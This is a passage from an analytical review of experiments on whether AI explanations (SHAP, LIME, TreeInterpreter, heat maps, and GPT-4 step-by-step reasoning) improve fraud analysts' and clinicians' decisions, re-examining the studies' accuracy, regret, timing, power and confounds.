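|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
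| Score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points and cut the average time from 79 to 51 seconds. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, frauds caught, escalations or revenue lost. SHAP explanations slowed the analysts by 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter explanations by 14, both significant increases. LIME explanations added 6 seconds, which was not a significant increase.

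Accuracy is a poor measure of performance at this fraud rate. An analyst who approved every payment would catch no fraud but would be right 85 percent of the time, more often than the professionals were in any arm.

### What a wrong decision costs

The merchant loses more from a missed fraud than from an honest order turned away, and more from a large order than a small one. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured *percent dollar regret*, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With *v* for the value of an order, it is

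Regret = [ Σ<sub>honest, rejected</sub> (β + δλ)v + Σ<sub>fraud, approved</sub> αv ] / Σ<sub>all honest</sub> (1 + λ)v.

The researchers set the four parameters from the merchant's records and from conversations with the analysts:

- λ = 3 is the customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of the present order. Customers had come back 2.3 times a year on average.
- β = 0.5 is the chance that a rejected customer abandons the purchase instead of paying another way. The records could not show how often this happens, so the researchers treated the two outcomes as equally likely.
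- δ = 0.1 is the chance that a rejected customer never returns.
- α = 3 is the cost of a missed fraud, again as a multiple of the order. Besides the immediate loss, it covers the risks of attracting more fraud and incurring penalties.

Suppose a merchant receives ten orders of $100, eight of them honest. Each honest order is worth $400 to the merchant, $100 now and $300 later, so perfect decisions would earn $3,200. An analyst who gets one order wrong is 90 percent accurate, but her regret depends on which kind of mistake she makes. If she rejects an honest order, the merchant loses an expected $50 from the sale and $30 from future sales, so regret is 80/3,200, or 2.5 percent. If she approves one of the two frauds, the merchant loses $300, and regret is 9.4 percent.

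These weights also imply when to reject an order. Approving an order with probability *p* of fraud costs 3*p* times its value on average, and rejecting it costs 0.8(1 − *p*) times its value, so rejection is cheaper once *p* passes about 21 percent. An analyst aiming for accuracy would reject only above 50 percent, and would approve many orders that the merchant would rather refuse.

The paper gives the missed-fraud weight as −3 because it treats the weight as negative revenue. But its printed formula adds up losses, so the weight must be +3, or every missed fraud would count as a gain. The results confirm this. If every order in the score arm had the same value, the analysts' error rates would give a regret of 9.1 percent with +3, close to the published 8.9 percent, and a negative regret with −3.

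The score improved accuracy, but the gain was worth little money because almost all of it came from fewer rejections of honest orders, which cost the merchant less than missed frauds. The share of frauds caught stayed at about 49 percent, and regret fell by only 0.6 points, which was not significant. Accuracy alone would therefore have overstated the benefit to the merchant. The researchers recalculated regret with a wide range of weights, including α from 1 to 6 and λ from 0 to 5, and no combination produced a significant difference between arms.

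A weakness of this measure is that a few expensive orders can dominate it. If all orders had equal value, the error rates would give a regret of 9.7 percent in the LIME arm and 11.2 percent in the arm with irrelevant features. The published figures are 11.6 and 9.7 percent, so the ranking is reversed. The analysts missed more frauds with the irrelevant features, but apparently on less expensive orders.

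### Ten minutes per escalation

The average times also need careful reading, because they evidently include the ten minutes added for each escalation. Amarasinghe and colleagues list that penalty among the values they used to calculate decision time, and they name fewer escalations as a major reason decisions were faster with the score. Multiplying an arm's escalation rate by 600 seconds gives its average penalty per decision, and subtracting that from its average time leaves the time the analysts themselves spent.

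| Arm | Average seconds | Due to escalations | Analysts' own time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 79.2 | 35.4 | 43.8 |
| Score | 51.3 | 13.2 | 38.1 |
| Score and SHAP | 67.3 | 19.2 | 48.1 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 16.8 | 48.8 |
| Score and LIME | 57.7 | 15.6 | 42.1 |
| Score and random features | 56.3 | 7.2 | 49.1 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 9.6 | 52.6 |

About 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved came from analysts sending fewer payments to a senior colleague, and their own work got only about 6 seconds faster. The 22 seconds are a real saving if the senior colleague does need ten minutes. Most of the time that explanations added was the analysts' own, about 10 seconds for SHAP and TreeInterpreter and 4 for LIME. The analysts seem to have read the panel in addition to the payment data, whereas the researchers had hoped it would direct them to the data that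 mattered.

The pattern was weaker in the earlier experiment, which had no escalation and so no penalty. Analysts took longer with SHAP and LIME than with the score alone, and slightly less time with TreeInterpreter, but none of these differences was significant.

### Placebo explanations and rising confidence

In the later experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues gave both placebo panels the same layout as the real ones but assigned the colours at random. One placebo showed random features from the model, which looked plausible, while the other showed irrelevant features, such as the number of cents in the price. The analysts saw the two kinds mixed together so that a long run of absurd panels would not change how they approached the task.

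The placebos did about as well as SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME on revenue lost and accuracy. The content of the real panels therefore seems to have contributed little to any effect they had on the analysts' decisions.

Analysts took 11 seconds longer with SHAP than with random features, a placebo, but the whole difference comes from escalations. The analysts' own time was 48 seconds with SHAP and 49 with random features. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts were slower with SHAP because it came first among the explanation arms and the placebos came last, by which time the analysts had learned to ignore unhelpful panels. But since their own time barely changed, they were apparently still reading the panels at the end.

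The paper describes the placebo arms as very similar to the others, but the share of frauds caught is an exception. Analysts caught 29.9 percent of frauds when shown the irrelevant features, compared with 49.3 percent when shown only the score. With about 75 frauds in each arm, that gap is roughly two and a half times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such arms. It is the most extreme of several comparisons, so some of it is probably luck. Still, a useless panel may do some harm, perhaps because a row of green entries reassures an analyst who would otherwise have been suspicious.

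The analysts' confidence did depend on what the panel contained. After every decision in the later experiment, they rated how sure they were and whether they had enough information. They gave the top confidence rating to 12 percent of decisions with the data alone, 24 percent with the score, 27 percent with SHAP, 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. Only the TreeInterpreter and LIME results were significantly higher than the result with the score alone. The analysts rated the information as good for 54 percent of decisions with the score and for 60 to 68 percent with explanations.

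Part of that rise might be due to practice, since ratings went up as the experiment progressed. But practice cannot be the whole reason, because ratings fell when the analysts saw the placebos at the end. Confidence dropped to about its level in the score-only arm, and the analysts rated the information as worse than when they had only the transaction data, although they still had that data and the score too. They could evidently tell a sensible panel from a silly one, but this did not help them find fraud. They also escalated less often with the placebos than in any other arm, so lower confidence did not lead them to ask for help.

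The 2026 audit by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, which Jesus co-authored, also found confidence without better decisions. Opinions about particular methods were less consistent between the two studies. In the earlier experiment, the three analysts gave LIME the lowest marks for helping them decide faster, possibly because one feature appeared in about 90 percent of its panels. In the later one, the same analysts were most confident with LIME and rated its information highest.

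### What the changes in design can explain

In the later experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the fraud rate, the measure of success, the option to escalate, the placebo arms, the number of payments and the questions after each decision. They changed all of these at once, so comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of any one change. But some of the changes can be ruled out as reasons for the reversal.

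Different measures of success cannot explain the disagreement, because both papers report accuracy. The score lowered accuracy by 11 points in the earlier experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the later one, so the results conflict even without considering dollar amounts. The placebo arms cannot explain the disagreement either, because they were run last.

Escalation probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree, because it would push the results in the opposite direction. An escalated payment counts as a correct decision, and the analysts escalated most often when they had only the data. This raises the measured accuracy of the data-only arm and makes the score look less useful than it otherwise would.

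The difference in fraud rates is the most obvious possible explanation, and it could matter in two ways. First, changing the share of fraudulent payments changes an analyst's measured accuracy even if the analyst's habits stay the same. The table removes this effect by showing accuracy in both experiments for an even mix of fraudulent and legitimate payments.

| Accuracy on an even mix | Earlier experiment | Later experiment |
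|---|---|---|
| Data only | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| Score | 52.7% | 68.7% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.5% | 63.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.4% | 64.2% |
| Score and LIME | 58.5% | 65.4% |

The two studies still disagree, but most of the difference is in the score-only results. Analysts who saw only the score did 16 points better in the later experiment, while those who saw only the data or any of the explanations did between 4 and 8 points better. Whether explanations seem to help or hinder depends almost entirely on which experiment's score-only result they are compared with.

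The analysts' expectations about the fraud rate may also have mattered. They knew from their work that fraud was fairly rare in the review band, and they seem to have kept to that belief. In the stages with data only, they approved 75 percent of payments when nearly half were fraudulent and 72 percent when 15 percent were. Amarasinghe and colleagues reasonably suggest that the mismatch between expected and actual fraud rates hurt performance in the earlier experiment. But the mismatch was present at every stage of that experiment, so it does not explain a drop in performance when the score appeared.

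If the score had made the analysts less suspicious, for example because they knew that payments with such scores rarely turn out to be fraudulent in their regular work, they would have rejected fewer frauds and fewer honest payments. Instead, they rejected fewer frauds and more honest payments, so they had become worse at telling the two apart. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score was unhelpful because every reviewed payment lies close to the model's decision threshold, but that was equally true in the later experiment, where the score did not make analysts worse in this way.

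Chance could plausibly explain much of the remaining disagreement. On an even mix, the score's effect was −7.3 points in the earlier experiment and +3.7 in the later one. This 11-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so chance alone would produce one at least this large roughly one time in fifteen. That calculation treats every decision as independent, but three people made all of them, so it probably understates the uncertainty. Having more payments per arm was therefore probably one of the most valuable changes in the later design.

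Experience may also help explain the disagreement. The analysts had already used the score and the panels in the earlier experiment, and in the later one they caught a larger share of the frauds in every arm that both experiments shared. Counting escalated frauds as caught explains some of the improvement. In the TreeInterpreter arm, for instance, the analysts rejected 26 of 74 frauds and escalated another 4, according to a breakdown by Martin and colleagues. The rejections alone were 35 percent of the frauds, still well above the 26 percent in the earlier experiment.

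The effect of the questions asked after each decision is harder to assess. In the earlier experiment, analysts answered questions about the explanation's relevance and usefulness only in the stages that had explanations. Expecting these questions may have led them to study those payments more closely. In the later experiment, analysts answered the same questions in every arm, which removes this possible bias.

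Amarasinghe and colleagues are right that design choices can change a conclusion, and the gap between accuracy and regret in their data is good evidence for this. The reversal between the two experiments is weaker evidence, because neither found that explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone.

### How much the later result rules out

Finding no significant difference is informative only if the experiment would have been likely to detect a real one. Each arm had 500 payments, but only about 75 of them (15 percent) were fraudulent, and only those payments can be used to measure whether an explanation helps analysts catch fraud.

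The analysts caught 49.3 percent of frauds with the score and 38.4 percent with SHAP. A fall of 11 points would matter a great deal to a merchant. Its standard error is roughly

√( 0.493 × 0.507 / 75 + 0.384 × 0.616 / 75 ) ≈ 0.081,

or 8.1 points. The fall is therefore about 1.35 standard errors, short of the 1.645 required at the 10 percent level. The corresponding 90 percent interval runs from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 2. If SHAP really did reduce the share of frauds caught by 11 points, an experiment of this size would detect it less than four times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 250 frauds per arm, which means nearly 1,700 payments.

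The data are thus compatible with SHAP having no effect on frauds caught or causing a serious loss, but hardly with a substantial gain. Analysts caught fewer frauds with each of the five panels, placebos included, than with the score alone. Across the five panels, they caught 37 percent of about 375 frauds, which is 12 points lower than with the score alone, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors. Nobody planned that comparison in advance, and the score arm came before all the panels, so tiredness or a change in the analysts' standards could have produced the same pattern. Analysts also rejected a smaller share of all payments with most of the panels, which would let more frauds through even if they were just as good at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones.

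The effect on revenue is even harder to estimate. From the same data, Martin and colleagues calculated 90 percent intervals for the analysts' regret, the share of possible revenue lost: 6.8 to 11.2 percent with the score, 7.8 to 11.6 with SHAP, 8.1 to 11.9 with TreeInterpreter and 8.7 to 14.5 with LIME. The widths of the first two intervals suggest that, compared with the score, SHAP could have saved the merchant about 2.4 percent of its possible revenue or cost it about 3.4 percent. An explanation would have had to cut regret by about 4.4 percentage points, or nearly half, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Most merchants would pay for an explanation panel with a smaller effect than that.

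The fraud model's own losses also varied between arms, which suggests that some arms had harder payments. Analysts improved on the model's result for the same payments by 4.8 points with LIME, 4.1 with the score alone, 1.2 with SHAP and 0.2 with TreeInterpreter. LIME did best on this comparison but had the worst regret of any arm, so the ranking deserves little trust.

Amarasinghe and colleagues report statistical power only for decision time, where they found significant differences. They put it at 90 percent for the effect of the score and almost 70 percent for the effect of explanations. They calculated these figures from the effects they observed, so a significant result was bound to have respectable power. They give no figure for regret, on the grounds that no difference was significant. But readers most need a power figure when a result is null, so that they can tell whether the experiment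 could have detected an effect large enough to matter to the merchant.

The study had only three analysts, and adding more payments would not fix that. One analyst decided much faster than the other two, though the pattern across arms was similar for all three. After adjusting for differences between analysts and for order value, the researchers still found a slowdown of 16 seconds with SHAP and 14 with TreeInterpreter. This makes the result more secure, but only for these three people. Amarasinghe and colleagues reply that these were all the analysts available for this merchant's reviews. That is a good answer for the merchant's own decision about whether to install the panel, but not for other fraud teams.

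The fixed order of the arms is a limitation of both experiments. The analysts always began with the data, then received the score, and then saw explanations, so any effect of practice or boredom is mixed up with the effect of the new information. Practice normally makes people faster, so it may have exaggerated the time saved by the score. It cannot explain why the analysts slowed down when the explanations appeared, so the slowdown is the most secure finding about explanations in either experiment. A merchant deciding whether to show explanations would have evidence that they slow analysts down and no demonstrated benefit to weigh against it.

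### What the analysts asked for

After the later experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed all three analysts, who suggested two improvements. The analysts wanted more context for the highlighted features, such as how those features matched up with past decisions, so that they could learn over time when to trust them. They also wanted the explanation to change the screen by bringing forward the information that mattered for the payment they were reviewing. The panel they had tested left the full record as it was and added six more items to read.

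The analysts' request for context fits their complaint that the experiment lacked the regular feedback they get at work. They also had only a short time with each kind of panel, so they had little chance to learn whether a red entry for an unfamiliar device was usually a good reason to reject. Amarasinghe and colleagues propose giving analysts a training period and a performance review with each panel, and measuring only the decisions they make afterwards.

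Zhang and colleagues introduced written summaries at OCBC in response to a similar complaint, and the bank's analysts welcomed them. But analysts' approval is weak evidence that their decisions improved. The merchant's analysts also said they were better informed with SHAP, yet they took longer with it and caught no more fraud.

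## Clinicians: do explanations add anything to the advice?

Only three fraud analysts took part in the merchant's two experiments. Medical researchers have tested explanations on much larger groups, sometimes hundreds of clinicians, so one or two people's habits affect the results less. But many of these experiments, like the 2018 test with anaesthetists by Lundberg and colleagues, compare an AI that explains its advice with no AI at all, so they cannot show what the explanation adds.

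### Gains over having no AI

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of explanations for medical images. Of the 34 that explicitly measured an effect on decisions, it counted 23 as positive. But it accepted comparisons with either AI without explanations or no AI at all, so some of the positive results may reflect the AI's advice rather than the explanations.

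In one study with a positive result, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's advice alone, and 88.5 percent with both the advice and saliency maps. The advice therefore supplied 5.2 of the 6 percentage points gained, and the saliency maps added 0.8.

Some experiments cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the advice. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten images of skin conditions. The model listed the clinical signs it had detected, such as "plaque" or "scale", and sliders let the doctors correct a sign and see whether the diagnosis changed. Seven doctors used the sliders, and 14 of their 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis.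 This is useful evidence about how doctors explore explanations, but all the doctors received them, so there was no comparison group to show whether explanations helped. The paper concludes that explanations brought people closer to the model without making them significantly more accurate, but only its companion experiment, in which 104 lay people played blackjack, included a group without explanations.

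A recent trial included plain advice, but its most prominent result compares explained advice with no AI. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the trial, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Fifty radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians looked for bleeding on 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with plain AI advice, and with AI advice plus annotations on the scan. When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI. A clinician who is right 80 percent of the time without AI would be right about 88 percent of the time with correct annotated advice.

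Some or all of this gain could come from the advice itself. The gain also covers only cases where the advice was right, so clinicians could have produced it just by following the advice more often. Yesil's summary directly compares the annotated version with plain advice only on clinicians' opinions, and they rated the annotated version slightly more useful.

In the trial, clinicians also lost more accuracy by rejecting right advice than by accepting wrong advice. The advice was right in 80 percent of cases, so they had four times as many chances to make the first mistake. With a less accurate model, overreliance could become the larger problem.

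### Experiments that included plain advice

Five experiments allow a comparison between explained advice and advice alone.

| Clinicians | Measure | No AI | Advice | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Correct tumour grades | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists | Balanced accuracy on skin lesions | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| 8 clinicians treating diabetes | Average error in insulin dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
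| 457 hospital clinicians | Correct causes of respiratory failure | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| 101 radiologists | Gain in accuracy over no AI | – | 5.0 points | 12.2 points |

In all five, clinicians did at least slightly better with the explanation, but only the dermatologists and radiologists showed a difference clearly larger than chance would often produce.

The neurosurgeons saw maps made with SmoothGrad, a method that averages the saliency maps of several slightly altered copies of a scan to remove noise. Their extra 0.8 points amount to about seven readings out of 875. Ud Din and colleagues add that 31 percent of the changes of mind that the maps prompted were wrong, with some surgeons led away from the correct grade.

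In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tried explanations closer to a specialist's own reasons. They trained their model partly on features that dermatologists had marked, so that it could name the established signs of melanoma and outline where it had found them. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half moles, with the model's advice alone. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again with both the advice and the explanations.

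Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of moles correctly identified, rose by 2.8 points, or less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. If explanations made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 20 would occur about one time in 13. The paper's own test, which also accounts for the size of each change, gives a chance of about one in 77.

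The 51 dermatologists who worked online improved by 3.2 points, and the 25 who worked on site with a dedicated eye-tracking device improved by 2.3 points. The on-site result was not statistically significant, but the two gains were similar and the on-site group was small. The session with explanations always came second, so practice may account for part of the improvement in both groups.

It is harder to tell whether the dermatologists became better at judging the advice or just followed it more often. In the 753 readings with eye-tracking data, they agreed with the model 644 times with plain advice and 658 times with explanations. The model was usually right, so agreeing with it more often would by itself have raised their accuracy. They also looked at more points on the screen when they had explanations, whether or not they agreed with the model.

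In an earlier experiment by the same team, explanations of this kind had produced a smaller gain that could easily have been due to chance. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the later result was better because their new model was more accurate, it showed only the explanation it was most confident in, and the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust after each image. These changes were made together, so we can't tell from the two experiments which ones mattered.

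The effect also varied between people. About a quarter of the dermatologists did worse with explanations, and years of experience did not predict who would benefit. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, studied this kind of variation among clinicians who estimated the stage of a pregnancy from scans. A hospital that relies on the average effect could give every doctor a tool that hinders some of them.

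### Insulin doses and medically sensible reasons

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a treatment decision. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 recorded cases, first unaided, then with the model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and the main reasons for it. At least a week passed between rounds. Three specialists had agreed on a reference dose for each case.

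The average error fell by 0.13 units when clinicians saw the advice and by another 0.12 when they also saw the reasons. Neither drop was statistically significant on its own, but the combined drop was. With only eight clinicians, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect of the explanations. Confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 unaided to 7.79 with the advice and 8.49 with the reasons. Clinicians with one to three years of experience were more accurate with the full system than unaided, while the accuracy of more senior clinicians barely changed.

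The explanations were SHAP-style attributions, extended to pairs of features that act together. He and colleagues also built medical rules into the calculation and had three specialists review the results until these agreed with medical common sense. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after a cut in his lunchtime insulin. The method first listed this as a reason for a lower dose, but after revision it listed this as a reason for a higher one.

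If the model really did lower the dose because blood sugar rose, the first explanation was faithful and the revision hid a fault in the model, even though a doctor would find the revision more sensible. The specialists judged 74.3 percent of the revised reasons fully correct, up from 52.5 percent, but these ratings measure only how plausible the reasons were.

In a further test on ten cases, He and colleagues secretly replaced the reasons with shuffled ones. The explanations then helped less and became harmful for some clinicians, especially junior ones. Content seems to have mattered more to the clinicians than to the fraud analysts, who had done about as well with placebo explanations as with real ones. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may reflect lower confidence rather than worse doses.

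### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

The largest gain over plain advice comes from an experiment with a language model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 radiologists in the United States. Each read 20 short case descriptions from a medical journal's quiz, with CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis. The advice came from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, which is well behind current models.

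The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. The first had no AI; the second saw a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning; the third saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification; and the fourth saw one diagnosis with the step-by-step reasoning behind it. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning (95 percent interval, 0.3 to 14.2).

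To produce the three formats, the researchers gave GPT-4 three different instructions, and these changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations.

| Format | Cases the model got right, out of 20 | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists' accuracy where all formats were equally right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 77.6% |
| Bare diagnosis | 15 | 5.0 points | 89.6% |
| Ranked list | 13 with the first answer, 16 with any of the five | 2.5 points | 95.8% |
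| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 12.2 points | 94.0% |

Asking a language model to reason in steps often improves its answers, and here it raised the model's accuracy from 75 to 80 percent. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning therefore received better advice as well as a fuller explanation. To separate the two effects, Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

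They reply that this restriction removes the cases in which the model's support made the most difference. This reply is partly convincing. The published percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and the radiologists did so well on them that the model was almost certainly right every time, which would leave no mistakes for an explanation to expose. Even so, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 4.4 points higher than those who saw only the diagnosis, a gap of about 1.6 standard errors. That is compatible with no effect, but also with the full 7.2 points.

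Across all 20 cases, radiologists who saw the ranked list were 9.7 points less accurate than those who saw the reasoning, but on the eight comparable cases they were 1.8 points more accurate. Much of the list's disadvantage may therefore have come from its poorer first answers.

Spitzer and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct and, unlike the restricted comparison, used every case. The odds of a right answer were about 1.66 times as high in the step-by-step group as in the group shown only the diagnosis (95 percent interval 1.10 to 2.49). This is the best evidence that the step-by-step format itself helped.

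But the adjustment relies on a small number of cases in which the formats differed. It may also overstate the practical benefit of the longer format, because it estimates how the formats would compare if their explanations were equally correct, and a hospital that chose the longer format would get its errors too. The paper's percentages imply that about 12 of the 20 step-by-step explanations contained errors, compared with 5 of the 20 brief ones. In other checks, the lead over the bare diagnosis was significant only at the 10 percent level after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and computer skills, and it fell to 2.5 points after adjustment for decision time and text length.

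The paper's figures on how often radiologists followed the model show where the 7.2 points came from. The figures below are averages over all cases of each kind.

| | Bare diagnosis | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with right advice | 75% | 80% |
| Radiologists accepted right advice | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Radiologists accepted wrong advice | 28.3% | 30.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all answers that were right because the radiologist accepted right advice. This share is 66.7 percent for the bare diagnosis and 73.9 percent for step-by-step reasoning, and the 7.2-point difference accounts for the entire effect. About 4.4 of those points come from the model being right in one more case, and about 2.8 from radiologists accepting right advice more often. This split is rough because the model may have been right about different cases in the two formats,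 and an extra right answer helps more on a hard case than on an easy one.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists becoming better at spotting the model's mistakes. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, since radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first answer 63 to 80 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that seeing five named options makes doctors less likely to think of a sixth. But radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. They also accepted more than 90 percent of the right diagnoses whether or not the explanation was correct, which suggests they weren't checking the steps closely.

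Step-by-step reasoning did best, and the source of the gain might not matter to a hospital choosing between these ways of using GPT-4. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers would need to hold each case's diagnosis constant and vary only the explanation.

### Models that are wrong on purpose

Ordinary experiments contain few wrong answers, so they can't easily measure whether explanations help clinicians catch them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues therefore trained some models to be biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The model's heat map highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Regulators have hoped that clinicians would notice such clues.

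A study published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, then three with advice from a normal model and three with advice from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the advice and 226 to see heat maps as well.

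| | Change in accuracy with advice | Change with advice and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a 95 percent interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have been less than two-thirds of what clinicians lost with the biased model. With the normal model, heat maps added 1.5 points, well within the margin of error.

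The heat maps in this experiment did reveal the fault, so a researcher who tested them for faithfulness would have had reason to approve them. Yet most of the harm remained when clinicians saw them. Jabbour points out that an explanation can help only if the clinician understands what it means. A clinician will recognise a bright collarbone as a warning only if they know that the colours show what the model relied on, and that it should have relied on the lungs. Each clinician also saw a biased model in only three cases, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

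Ud Din and colleagues describe experiments with similar results. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions, even though the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. Another team tracked physicians' eyes and found that they paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe, which makes the explanation unlikely to expose a mistake.

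More detail can make clinicians less accurate. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, 28 clinicians were most accurate with the simplest version of the advice. As the researchers added maps of the tumour and further information, accuracy fell and the clinicians found the output harder to understand. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, clinicians in a larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, also performed best when they saw only the model's prediction. People relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own view.

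### How much good evidence the reviews found

Ud Din and colleagues rated only 8 of their 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, because one person's habits could dominate the result. The median study had ten clinicians. Many studies didn't measure decisions, and asked clinicians only whether an explanation was clear, trustworthy or useful. These ratings were mostly favourable, but 27 ophthalmologists in one study often overestimated how well they understood what they saw.

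Of the eight studies with a low risk of bias, only two, one with neurosurgeons and one with breast cancer clinicians, appear to compare diagnostic accuracy with advice alone to accuracy with advice and an explanation. Neither found a significant benefit from the explanations. Most of the others measured understanding, satisfaction or perceived usefulness, and one observed doctors using a system in a working hospital.

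This also affects the review's conclusion that examples and clinical concepts look more promising than heat maps. In the study the review treats as the strongest support for examples, 118 participants saw how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer. They found this more satisfying and trustworthy than heat maps, but they were not medical experts.

Small studies offer some evidence that explanations help clinicians. In one, 16 readers improved from 78.8 to 80.9 percent when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians became more accurate and better at judging when to trust the AI when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Seven radiologists did well with explanations in clinical terms on prostate scans, while ten others had found heat maps hard to understand and badly placed. The prostate studies also differed in design, so they are weak evidence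 at best that clinical terms work better than heat maps.

The evidence is thinner still outside radiology departments. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of AI for images taken at the point of care, for example with a handheld ultrasound scanner or a smartphone. Fifteen did not mention explanations and two showed them to users. None tested whether users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them. Users of these devices are often not specialists, so they may be less able than radiologists to check the advice.

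### What separates the gains from the null results

The two clear gains came from explanations that gave clinicians reasons in medical language. A dermatologist can look for the sign named in the explanation, and a radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan. Most of the null results, including those for the neurosurgeons, came from heat maps, which show only where to look. Seeing coloured heat maps alongside the advice also did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists.

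This account is plausible, but the experiments do not establish it. The insulin explanations used medical terms but did not significantly improve on plain advice, and neither did the earlier version of the dermatologists' system. None of the five experiments compared heat maps with named clinical signs while keeping the advice the same. Much of the contrast could also be due to chance. Gains of 2.8 points in one experiment and 0.8 in another may reflect the same small benefit, since few of these experiments were precise enough to detect a difference that small.

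Both clear gains could also have another cause. The dermatologists had seen the images before, and the radiologists received more accurate advice. The explanations may still have helped, but the neurosurgeons, who showed no detectable gain, received the same advice throughout, and the hospital clinicians were randomly assigned to see advice with or without explanations.

The effect of explanations differed more consistently by whether the advice was right or wrong. The radiologists' entire advantage over seeing only the diagnosis came from cases where the model was right. The dermatologists agreed slightly more with a model that was usually right. When Jabbour and colleagues made the advice wrong, heat maps did not reliably help, and the mammography experiment found no reduction in overreliance either. The exception is the small study that showed clinicians evidence for and against the advice,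 which is worth repeating with more clinicians because it gave them a reason to doubt the advice.

If an explanation mainly makes doctors more likely to accept the model's advice, its benefit depends on how often the model is right about their patients. A hospital could see a gain in a trial with its usual patients, then lose it when a new scanner or a different population makes the model less accurate.

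## Confounds in comparing explained with unexplained advice

People in an experiment may decide better with explanations for reasons other than the explanations themselves. A confound is anything besides the explanation that differs between two arms and could have changed the decisions by itself. The cases can be one such confound, because the same panel can help or harm the same analysts depending on how often the model is right.

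### How often the advice is right

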